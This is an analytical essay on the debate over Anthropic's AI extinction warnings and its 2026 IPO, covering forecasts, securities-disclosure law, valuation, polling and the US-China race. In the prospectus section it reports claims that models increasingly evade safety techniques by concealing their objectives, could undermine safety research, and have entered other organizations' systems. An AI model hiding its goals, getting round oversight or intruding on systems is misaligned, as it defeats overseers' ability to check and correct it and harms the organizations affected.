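Professional forecasters have been less worried. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which experts debated with superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap. However, the superforecasters' record on AI since then has been poor. They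 gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July of that year. Underestimating how fast AI improves weakens the case for preferring their extinction estimate to the experts', though it does not prove that they underestimated the danger.

Leading scientists disagree just as widely. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work behind modern AI, said in December 2024 that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within three decades. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, had told the Wall Street Journal two months earlier that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." LeCun argued that language models could not really reason, plan or understand the physical world. That argument is weaker now, because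 models have since become much better at reasoning and at long tasks. Moreno could have cited LeCun or the superforecasters if he had wanted to argue that 10 percent was too high.

### Critics who wanted stronger or clearer warnings

Many of Amodei's critics thought he had said too little. The best-known pessimists, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. They want an international halt. By their standard, a 25 percent chance of things going badly is far too optimistic, and an extra year or two is far too little time.

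Others accepted the warning but thought little had come of it. For example, paddo wrote that Amodei's agreement with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing", because Amodei endorsed the diagnosis and went on building. This overlooks the commitment to embedded evaluators, which places some obligation on Anthropic, but Amodei did not promise to stop or delay any particular model.

The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race. But he questioned whether the AI industry should do the pacing, or police itself at all, and concluded that people should take Amodei's writing "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power". Karpf and Moreno both objected to Amodei selling a technology while telling the country how to fear it, but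 Moreno wanted him to sound more hopeful and Karpf wanted somebody else to make the decisions.

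## Can a company warn of extinction and still sell shares to the public?

It can, and US law comes close to forcing the company to give the warning. Moreno asked how Anthropic could invite people to invest their savings in a product that it said might kill them. Congress settled the legal question in the 1930s by allowing companies to offer the public almost any lawful investment, however risky, if they tell buyers the truth about it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews whether a prospectus discloses enough, not whether the shares are worth buying, and companies must state this on the prospectus. Shares in tobacco companies trade on the same terms, although the companies acknowledge that smoking causes fatal diseases.

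State officials used to have more power to protect savers from their own investment choices. In 1980 Massachusetts regulators stopped Apple from selling its IPO shares to residents because they thought the shares were too risky. Congress took that power away in 1996 for shares listed on the major exchanges, so no state could have blocked Anthropic's IPO on the grounds that its product was frightening. The law leaves investors to decide whether the shares are a sensible purchase, and Anthropic to decide whether it should make money from a technology it fears.

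### The duty to describe risks

A prospectus has to follow Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on what companies must disclose. Item 105 requires a "Risk Factors" section covering the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky. The company must explain how each risk affects it, and put risks that any business might face at the end. If the section is longer than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages.

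The important legal test is whether a risk is "material". In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the court said that judges should weigh the likelihood of an uncertain event against the size of its effect. A 1 percent chance of losing everything costs an investor as much on average as a 10 percent chance of losing a tenth. A company therefore can't leave a catastrophe out of its disclosures just because it is unlikely. A chief executive who has put the odds of disaster at one in four would find it hard to call the danger immaterial.

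Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers enforce this duty by suing if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained a false statement of material fact when it took effect. They can also sue if the company left out a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. Buyers do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them, and they usually do not have to show that they read the document.

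A company has few defenses once a buyer proves such an error. It can show that the buyer already knew the truth, or that something else made the shares fall. The chief executive must sign the document, and the executives who sign it are also liable, as are the directors and the banks that sell the shares, unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. Buyers can recover up to the offering price, and Anthropic eventually raised about $81 billion, so leaving out a warning could have been very expensive.

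### Could Anthropic have played the danger down?

Anthropic would have taken a legal risk if its prospectus had said it believed the chance of a catastrophe was remote. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement is a false statement if the company does not sincerely hold it. Amodei had given his 25 percent estimate on a stage in Washington, and a lawyer for someone who bought shares could have used the recording as evidence. Omitting the subject would also have been risky, because Item 105 requires companies to disclose material risks and Section 11 covers omissions.

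Vague warnings can also mislead. In 2023 a federal appeals court in California let shareholders pursue a lawsuit against Facebook for describing the misuse of user data as something that might happen when it already had. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organizations' systems. If it had told investors only that a model "could" do this one day, it would have risked a similar lawsuit.

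Amodei had more freedom in interviews and speeches than in the prospectus. Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on securities fraud, requires proof that the speaker intended to deceive or was reckless. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the part of the rule that covers misleading statements. Amodei could lawfully have spent October talking about cures for diseases, as long as he did not contradict the prospectus, so Moreno was not asking him to do anything illegal. But if Amodei had reassured television audiences while his lawyers warned investors about extinction, he would have been much easier to accuse of hypocrisy.

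The threat of liability comes from disasters smaller than extinction, because people would still be alive to sue. If a group of Claude agents shut down a hospital network next year and Anthropic's shares lost half their value, buyers would check whether the risk factors had left out anything the company knew.

The website The State of AI argued that this threat makes the prospectus different from Amodei's earlier warnings. It said Anthropic had little to lose by talking about existential risk for five years, because doing so helped the company stand out, whereas in risk factors managers state their beliefs under legal liability. The site is right that a company can be penalized for saying too little. But a company faces almost no legal penalty for warning too much, and lawyers add risk factors partly to protect their clients. The extinction warning in the prospectus is consistent with Anthropic's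 managers being sincere, but it is weaker evidence of their sincerity than their earlier warnings, which no law required.

### What Anthropic told investors

Stan wrote on October 5 that Anthropic's prospectus had already warned investors about US government action. The company did not publish a prospectus until October 26, but Stan was referring to an earlier version that had reached the press. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters story from October 2, describes a copy that Reuters had seen. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*, had reported the warning about humanity on September 29, so Moreno could have known that Anthropic was telling investors the same thing it told everyone else.

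*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the published S-1 devotes about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the length at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. Anthropic kept the leaked draft's warning of existential risk and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern.

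Some of the more specific warnings are at least as troubling. Anthropic says Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. If the models were misaligned, they could damage the work meant to detect the misalignment. Anthropic also tells investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". It says the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

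Government actions had already cost Anthropic business. In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models after the company refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In June, the Commerce Department restricted exports of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled them for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that the government could take similar action again.

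Anthropic also warned that its positions on safety could hurt its business by making it a target of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Nolan lists Amodei's reputation among the notable risk factors. Moreno, a senator in the governing party, wrote his letter three weeks before Anthropic published the warning, and it was a mild example of the kind of reaction the company described.

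Some readers thought the prospectus was too calm. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries a great deal about extinction, complained in his close reading, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), that it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and plays the danger down "quite a lot". If he is right, the prospectus came closer to the tone Moreno wanted than Amodei's public statements did.

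Chakravorti (2026) objected in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the company had said little about the risks to everyone else, and he proposed a second prospectus for the public. The gap exists because Item 105 is meant to cover dangers to an investment. If AI put a million people out of work and Anthropic's profits rose as a result, securities law would give the company little reason to discuss the job losses at length.

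### Limits on promotional talk

Moreno asked Amodei to say more about the benefits of AI when securities law limited Anthropic's publicity. Section 5 of the Securities Act prohibits a company from offering shares to the general public before it files a registration statement, and the SEC interprets "offer" broadly enough to include publicity that builds interest in the shares. A confidential draft does not count as a filing, so on October 5 Anthropic was still in the strictest period. It could gauge interest among large professional investors but could not yet offer shares to the general public.

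A narrow exception called Rule 135 lets a company announce that it is planning an offering. In a June 1 notice under that rule, Anthropic named the type of shares, said it had not set a number or a price, and stated that the notice was not an offer to sell. After the public filing on October 26, the company could begin to market the shares, but any written offer had to be a prospectus that met the SEC's requirements. A company that breaks these rules may have to refund buyers.

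Google faced this problem in 2004, when *Playboy* published an interview with the company's founders shortly before its IPO. Google responded by adding the whole interview to its prospectus, which made the company legally responsible for what the founders had said.

Amodei could still talk about AI and medicine in general terms, as he had for years. A new campaign about how Claude strengthens the country would have been riskier, since regulators might have seen it as an attempt to build demand for the company's shares. Warnings are less likely to look like a sales pitch, although they can work as one, because a product powerful enough to threaten civilization also sounds very valuable.

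### The $2 trillion valuation

In his letter, Moreno put the $2 trillion valuation at about 42 times Anthropic's revenue, which implies revenue of about $48 billion a year. Anthropic had never earned that much in a year. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that its revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026.

The figure almost certainly comes from a run rate, which is a company's recent revenue multiplied up to a full year. *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), which the AI company AllMind published in September, divided $2 trillion by the $47 billion run rate that Anthropic had stated in May and got 42.6. Multiplying quarterly revenue by four gives another way to check Moreno's number:

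| Measure of annual revenue | Amount | $2 trillion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by Moreno's figures | about $48 billion | 42 |
| Run rate stated in May | $47 billion | 43 |
| Second quarter of 2026, times four | just over $46 billion | 43 |
| Third quarter of 2026, times four | $68 billion | 29 |

Moreno's multiple was reasonable when he wrote, because the third quarter had ended only five days earlier and Anthropic had not yet published the results. Once it did, the same valuation was about a third lower relative to revenue. Mowshowitz used an early figure of $16.8 billion for the quarter instead of $17 billion, which makes the multiple 30.

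A run rate assumes that a fast-growing company will at least keep up its latest pace. The $2 trillion valuation looks much higher when compared with the revenue Anthropic had already earned. It is about 53 times the roughly $38 billion the company brought in over the 21 months from January 2025 through September 2026. The large American companies in the S&P 500 have together traded at roughly three times their annual revenue in recent years.

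These multiples are a better reason for savers to be careful than the one Moreno emphasized. Anyone who pays 29 times revenue is betting on years of rapid growth, and that growth could stop for ordinary reasons, such as a better model from Google. It could also stop if governments slowed the whole industry, as Amodei was asking them to do.

### Does the risk of extinction make the shares a bad buy?

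A columnist in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the end of civilization "a doozy of a risk factor". Strangely, it has little effect on which shares a person should buy. If *p* is the probability that AI kills everyone, then the expected value of any share is:

(1 − *p*) × its value if humanity survives

Suppose Anthropic's share will be worth $120 if people are still around, and a supermarket's share will be worth $110. With a 10 percent chance of extinction, the expected values fall to $108 and $99. Both are a tenth lower, and Anthropic's is still the better buy. Supermarket shares, bonds, gold and cash offer no protection, because they would all be worthless after extinction too. Someone who takes the danger very seriously might save less and spend more now, but that is a reason to buy fewer investments of every kind.

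The calculation changes if the worlds in which humanity survives differ from what investors expect. Governments might prevent extinction by strictly limiting AI, for example, which would make AI companies worth less than their investors had hoped. An investor who agrees with Amodei about the danger should therefore consider how it might be avoided and who would pay for avoiding it.

Disasters short of extinction matter much more to the share price, because they can ruin one company without ruining others. If Claude agents caused the kind of damage that Amodei predicts from a future botnet, Anthropic could face lawsuits, bans and uninsured losses while a supermarket chain carried on trading. Investors can weigh the warnings about insurance, government action and loss of control roughly as they weigh other business risks. The extinction warning, which Moreno chose, has the least bearing on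 whether Anthropic is a better investment than something else.

The warnings do not seem to have deterred buyers. Their willingness to pay is weak evidence of how likely they think extinction is, since even someone who believed Hubinger's estimate could rationally prefer Anthropic's shares to others.

### Can Anthropic justify building what it fears?

An investment can be lawful and sensible but still wrong. Anthropic's defense starts from its founders' view that powerful AI is coming with or without them. If the company closed, OpenAI, Google, xAI and several Chinese companies would continue, and the industry would lose a leading developer that does a lot of safety research and has agreed to admit outside evaluators. Anthropic also thinks that it needs to work with the most capable models to learn how they go wrong, and that governments listen to it because it builds them. Building them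 requires computing power, which the IPO helps pay for. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

On this view, the warning is consistent with the share sale, because Anthropic is raising money to address a real danger that it believes it can reduce. The argument works only if Anthropic's presence lowers the total risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 25 percent without Anthropic, and its safety work cuts this by five percentage points. If competition from Anthropic also makes other companies rush, and this adds eight points, the chance rises to 28 percent, even if Anthropic is the most careful company. Nobody knows how large these effects are, and the people at Anthropic who estimate them have a large financial stake in the answer.

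The best objection is that every competitor can make the same argument. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google to develop powerful AI alone. Amodei and his colleagues then left OpenAI to build AI more safely, adding another competitor to the race. Any company can say that it must catch up to have influence, or stay ahead to keep it. If this reasoning never gives any company a reason to stop, it can't be what makes Anthropic's conduct safe. Amodei says that commercial competition increases the danger.

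The prospectus makes the objection harder to answer. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's central business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have its AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Amodei had named this process, recursive self-improvement, as a reason to slow down in September. Mowshowitz also reads the document as saying that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will pace its development only if the rest of the industry does too. These points would support a much stronger charge of hypocrisy than the mere existence of an IPO, but Anthropic published the prospectus after Moreno wrote his letter.

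Amodei can reply that a person can support higher taxes without volunteering to pay extra, because one person's money would achieve little and a law would make everyone contribute. Similarly, Anthropic can ask for limits on all frontier companies and keep competing until those limits exist. This argument shows that Amodei isn't contradicting himself, but it is weaker as a moral defense, because someone who pays no extra tax isn't adding to a danger that might kill everyone.

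Anthropic also cannot easily blame its new shareholders for what it does next. As a public benefit corporation, it does not have to put profit first, and Mowshowitz found that the founders will largely keep control through a special class of shares. They can slow down if they choose, although their commitments to computing suppliers would make this painful.

### Warren's letter about the same IPO

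Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Amodei on October 27, the day after Anthropic published its prospectus. She also worried about Americans who might buy the shares. The headline of Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns* (2026) quotes her as saying the company could leave them "Holding the Bag".

杨 reports that Warren asked Anthropic not only about safety and revenue but also about the spending commitments it can't cancel and its ties to large technology companies that invest in it, sell it computing power and contribute to its revenue. These ties can make growth look stronger than it is. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spends the money on that company's computing power, the cloud company reports new sales that it has in effect paid for itself. If Anthropic later can't meet its commitments, suppliers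 that borrowed to build data centers for it could also be in financial trouble. On the day of the listing, Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat* (2026) reported that Warren and other critics saw a danger to the whole financial system.

Warren's approach offers more to the savers Moreno had in mind. Someone deciding whether to buy shares at a very high price would benefit from knowing how much of the revenue comes from independent customers. More optimistic statements from Amodei would not help that person decide. As of the end of October, I found no public sign that Warren's letter had delayed the IPO.

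### Where the listing stands

Moreno expected the offering to start in October, which matched a Reuters report in Gulf Times, *Anthropic IPO launch said to shift towards mid-October* (2026), that said the company planned to list days before the midterm elections. But a company that files confidentially must publish its registration statement at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. Anthropic had not published its statement by October 5, which left little time for an October listing. It filed publicly on October 26, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19 under the ticker ANT.

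Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale raised $81.3 billion and broke SpaceX's June record of $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reported that Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of the shares, or about $16 billion worth, for individual investors. Moreno was therefore right that ordinary Americans would be invited to put in their savings. Many more will probably own the shares through index funds in their retirement accounts, without seeing the risk factors.

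Anthropic's shares first traded at $111.50, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. They closed that day at just over $97, which valued it at $1.3 trillion, according to Bhuiyan (2026) in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*. The price had fallen by only 13 percent, so the two valuations must use different share counts, roughly 18 billion and 13 billion. The higher count probably includes shares that employees and lenders have a right to receive later. At $1.3 trillion, Anthropic was worth about 19 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, less than half the multiple in Moreno's letter.

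Within days, early buyers had lost money. The shares closed at $81.91 on November 24, below the $83 offering price, after falling as low as $75.61 that day, according to *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026). They had recovered by December 4, when they rose 11 percent to close at $91.88, according to *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anyone who had bought at the offering price and held on was then about 11 percent ahead.

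## Do the warnings cause panic or weaken the United States against China?

Moreno also wrote that Amodei's warnings induce panic and that dwelling on the worst outcomes risks crowding out other concerns, and he raised the competition with China. These are claims about the warnings' effects on the country, so polls, experiments and the state of the AI industry can help test them.

### Concern, panic and crowding out

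Someone who thinks AI might cause a disaster and wants the government to prevent it is concerned. Panic is fear strong enough to make people act hastily, as when depositors rush to empty a sound bank. Fear can also be justified. Talk of extinction could crowd out other questions about AI by taking up so much of the debate that people neglect them, and this can happen even when the public is calm.

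Months before the September warnings, many Americans thought AI might kill everyone, but few treated it as urgent. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between May 29 and June 3. Of these, 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. The title's "don't care" may be unfair, since some people probably feel helpless. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, quote a Minnesota truck driver who brought up the *Terminator* films and said there was nothing he could do to control AI.

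After the warnings, more people wanted to slow AI down than to stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do. It found that 47 percent wanted companies to slow down, while 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found more support for slowing down than for stopping.

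In a Politico poll, 48 percent said AI was "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31 percent wanted it to continue, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). These views seem more drastic, but the question asked people to choose between pausing and continuing, so those who would have preferred slower development had to pick one or the other.

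None of these answers looks much like panic. Investors don't seem to have panicked either, since they bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares two months after Coxon resigned.

### Polls before and after September

Americans' opinion of AI was worsening well before September. A poll by Gallup (2026) and Bentley University, published in July, found that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026. The share had been 40 percent in 2023, so opinion had improved and then worsened. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported that nearly half of adults under 30 took the negative view.

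The Pew Research Center asks people whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reported for Pew in August that about half were more concerned. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) gives the figures as 52 percent more concerned and 9 percent more excited. Pew had also found 52 percent more concerned in 2023. Roser compared five surveys and found that wording affects the results a lot, because many people choose a middle answer when offered one. All five still found more Americans negative than positive.

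The most useful polls for judging whether September changed anything asked the same question before and after it. One is Quinnipiac's, whose earlier results appear in Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The other is a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 adults, conducted over four days ending on September 20 and described in Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026).

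| Poll | Answer | Before September 8, 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% |

Quinnipiac called its result "little changed". The Reuters/Ipsos figure was the highest since that question began in March, but it could be noise. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 percentage points. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin on the difference between them is larger:

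√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

A 3-point rise is within that margin. The 11-point jump in Quinnipiac's poll came between April 2025 and March 2026, months before the September commentary that Moreno called "panic-inducing."

Both questions are about the general effects of AI, and fear of extinction could have risen without changing the answers much. That fear was high in September. In the Politico poll, which Public First conducted online among 2,064 adults from September 13 to 15, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. That included 17 percent who called it "almost certain". Quinnipiac found 73 percent at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

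Such fears are not new, however. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (May 2023) reported that 61 percent believed AI could threaten civilization. The questions differ too much to show whether the fear has grown since then, because a person could believe that AI "could threaten civilization" without believing that it "will probably kill everyone".

In 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI might end the human race, and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026 among liberals, but went from 45 to 44 percent among conservatives. If the warnings of those three years frightened anyone, they mostly frightened liberals.

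### How much of this is Amodei's doing?

Even a clear rise in September would not have shown that Amodei caused it. Coxon's resignation post had more than 150 million views, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Hubinger gave his estimate the same evening. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI testing center, warned of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent risk of extinction was not unreasonable. Americans were also reading about job losses, data centers, and OpenAI's agents breaking into another company.

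On September 11, Solender described Congress as gripped by "AI panic" and attributed it to warnings from Anthropic insiders. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next day, and the CNN interview that Moreno quoted followed on September 13. Neither could have started the alarm Solender described, though they may have prolonged it.

Reuters found that 69 percent of respondents had followed news about major AI companies calling for slower development. Amodei was probably the best-known of the executives behind those calls, so he may have had some influence. But Altman and Musk made the same case, and a poll can't show which of them a respondent had in mind.

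The closest thing to a direct test is Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), which tried out arguments for AI regulation on the public. One message was that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Respondents supported the study's six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which suggests that people don't need to fear catastrophe to want rules for AI.

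Many Americans also distrust the AI leaders who give these warnings. In the Politico poll, about half thought AI leaders who warn of extinction sincerely believe it, but 26 percent thought they were marketing their products. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A chief executive whom most people distrust would have difficulty causing a panic, although some people may find a warning more believable from someone who sells the product.

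### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Critics on the left made the crowding-out argument long before Moreno did. They worried that talk of extinction would distract people from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society, or emphasized its benefits, then asked how much various dangers worried them. Because the assignment was random, they can attribute differences between the groups to the headlines, whereas differences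 between polls from different months could have other causes.

The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about it without reducing their concern about present harms. Every group worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. According to the University of Zurich, Gilardi concluded that the debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

This result weakens the charge that Amodei's warnings crowd out other concerns and slightly strengthens the charge that they cause alarm. If fear of extinction adds to other fears instead of replacing them, total worry goes up. But warnings are meant to raise concern, and the experiments measured concern, not panic.

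Moreno, however, complained that benefits and defenses were being neglected, while Hoes and Gilardi's main finding is about neglected harms. A person could keep worrying about biased software while forgetting that AI might help cure cancer. Reading a few headlines is also much weaker exposure than weeks of news about human extinction. And a Senate committee has limited time for hearings, so one concern could crowd out others in Congress even if it doesn't for individuals, who can hold several worries at once.

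Polls offer some indirect evidence that Americans still saw AI's potential benefits after the September warnings. Before the warnings, 57 percent of respondents to an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research. CBS News still found optimism about scientific advances in mid-September, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported on a poll conducted September 18–21.

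Poll respondents also remained concerned about more immediate dangers. In a Quinnipiac poll taken after the warnings, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, while 33 percent were more concerned about AI agents doing harm on their own. Ortutay and Sanders report that in a poll of 2,140 adults, conducted by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC from September 24 to 28, about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers.

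Some people who want the public to take AI risk seriously think talk of extinction is ineffective. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that it had not mobilized people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to imagine exponential growth. They found that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more than talk of extinction does. They wrote ten months before Coxon's post, which got far more attention than earlier warnings. It is too early to tell whether that attention will last.

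### Do the warnings leave out defense?

Stan quotes Moreno's complaint that the commentary does not tell Americans how AI can defend against the threats it describes. This is true of the remarks he chose, such as the "25 percent" figure, which does not explain how people could be protected.

In his longer writing, Amodei does discuss how to defend against the dangers he describes. His January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, follows its account of each danger with a discussion of defenses. Against engineered diseases, for example, he proposes filters that stop AI models from helping to make weapons, along with early detection of outbreaks, better air disinfection and faster vaccine development. Some of these defenses use AI. Few voters will read a 38-page essay, so Moreno could fairly ask Amodei to mention the defenses on television.

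Amodei also had a good example in Project Glasswing, which his company, Anthropic, launched in April 2026. The project uses AI to find flaws in important software so that its owners can repair them before attackers exploit them. Anthropic considered its Claude Mythos Preview model too good at hacking for general release, and instead gave access to organizations such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The model reads a program's code, looks for mistakes an intruder could use, and tests whether attacks based on them work. It found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw could have let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

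After a flaw is found, somebody has to confirm it, write a repair that doesn't break anything else, and get users to install it. When Anthropic announced the project in April, it said that more than 99 percent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. That count was early, and owners have had time to make repairs since. But volunteers maintain much of the world's free software, and they can't work through thousands of reports as quickly as a model can write them. Until a flaw is repaired, an attacker with a similar model may find it too.

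Glasswing therefore supports part of Moreno's complaint, since Amodei has an encouraging story about national security that he could tell more often. But the full story also supports Amodei's request for time. If AI finds flaws much faster than people can fix them, releasing more capable models more slowly gives defenders a chance to catch up.

There is less to tell people about defenses against the danger that most worries Hubinger. Companies use AI models to watch other AI models for bad behavior, but Hubinger said Anthropic had no plan clearly on track for keeping superintelligence under control. Nobody has built that defense yet, so Amodei can't honestly use it to reassure people.

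### The case that slowing down helps China

The argument about China deserves a fuller statement than Moreno seems to have given it. 李 reports only one remark from the letter, about not pausing or giving up the lead.

AI is becoming important to cyberattacks, intelligence, weapons and economic growth, so the country with the best models will have an advantage over its rivals. If AI does more and more of the research that produces the next AI, a country a few months ahead could extend its lead, and its rivals might never catch up.

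Suppose American models are six months ahead of Chinese ones and both countries are improving at the same speed. If American companies then slowed to half speed for a year and Chinese companies did not, the Americans would make six months' worth of progress, the Chinese would make twelve, and the lead would be gone. Washington could enforce a slowdown at home, but it would have to trust Beijing's word about what happens in Chinese data centers.

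People who fear extinction also have a reason to accept this argument, because if superintelligence is dangerous, it matters who builds it first. If a slowdown gave the lead to a government that jails its critics and admits no independent inspectors, both dictatorship and disaster might become more likely.

But this is an argument against slowing down, and Moreno was objecting to warnings. The warnings would weaken the United States only if the public believed them and persuaded Congress or the companies to slow down, and the slowdown was large enough to lose the lead. Trump rejected any slowdown, and by early December Congress had passed no law requiring one.

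However, the first part of the chain is already in place. Reuters found that 73 percent of Americans thought developing AI safely and responsibly was more important than keeping a lead over other countries, while 23 percent thought the lead was more important. The wording of that choice favors safety, since few people will support irresponsible development. Still, slightly fewer than half of respondents in the AP-NORC poll considered competing with China highly important, and Republicans were more likely to do so than Democrats. Moreno had reason to worry that voters cared less about the race than he did.

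### How large is the American lead?

The United States has a fairly small lead over China in AI. *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported in July that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones. The gap may be larger than comparisons of products on sale suggest, because the leading American companies also have stronger models that they have not released.

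Part of China's progress may come from copying. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude on a large scale. In distillation, a company asks a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This costs much less than working out how to build the stronger model. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products.

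Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of China's progress comes from distillation, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. If distillation explains a lot of that progress, the example of the lost six-month lead is too pessimistic, because slower American progress would give Chinese companies less to learn from and slow them somewhat too. They would still make progress, because they also do original research. Distillation is much less useful for overtaking the leader than for getting close, but Chinese companies would still overtake American ones if the Americans stopped for long enough.

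### Amodei's answer and its weaknesses

Amodei agrees with Moreno that losing to China would be dangerous. The Associated Press article *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) quotes him as writing that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States. He proposes slowing China down too, and using some of the American lead to work on safety.

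He wants to limit China's access to advanced chips. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of them, and American companies, especially Nvidia, design the best ones. Export controls can therefore hold back Chinese companies without holding back American ones. He would combine the controls with the coordination he proposed in September, which would start among democracies and then include authoritarian governments as far as verification allows.

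On this view, the United States can slow down and stay ahead of China as long as the delay is shorter than its lead. In November Amodei suggested that companies might wait 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. One such wait would probably fit within a lead of some months, but several in a row might not, unless the chip controls lengthened the lead.

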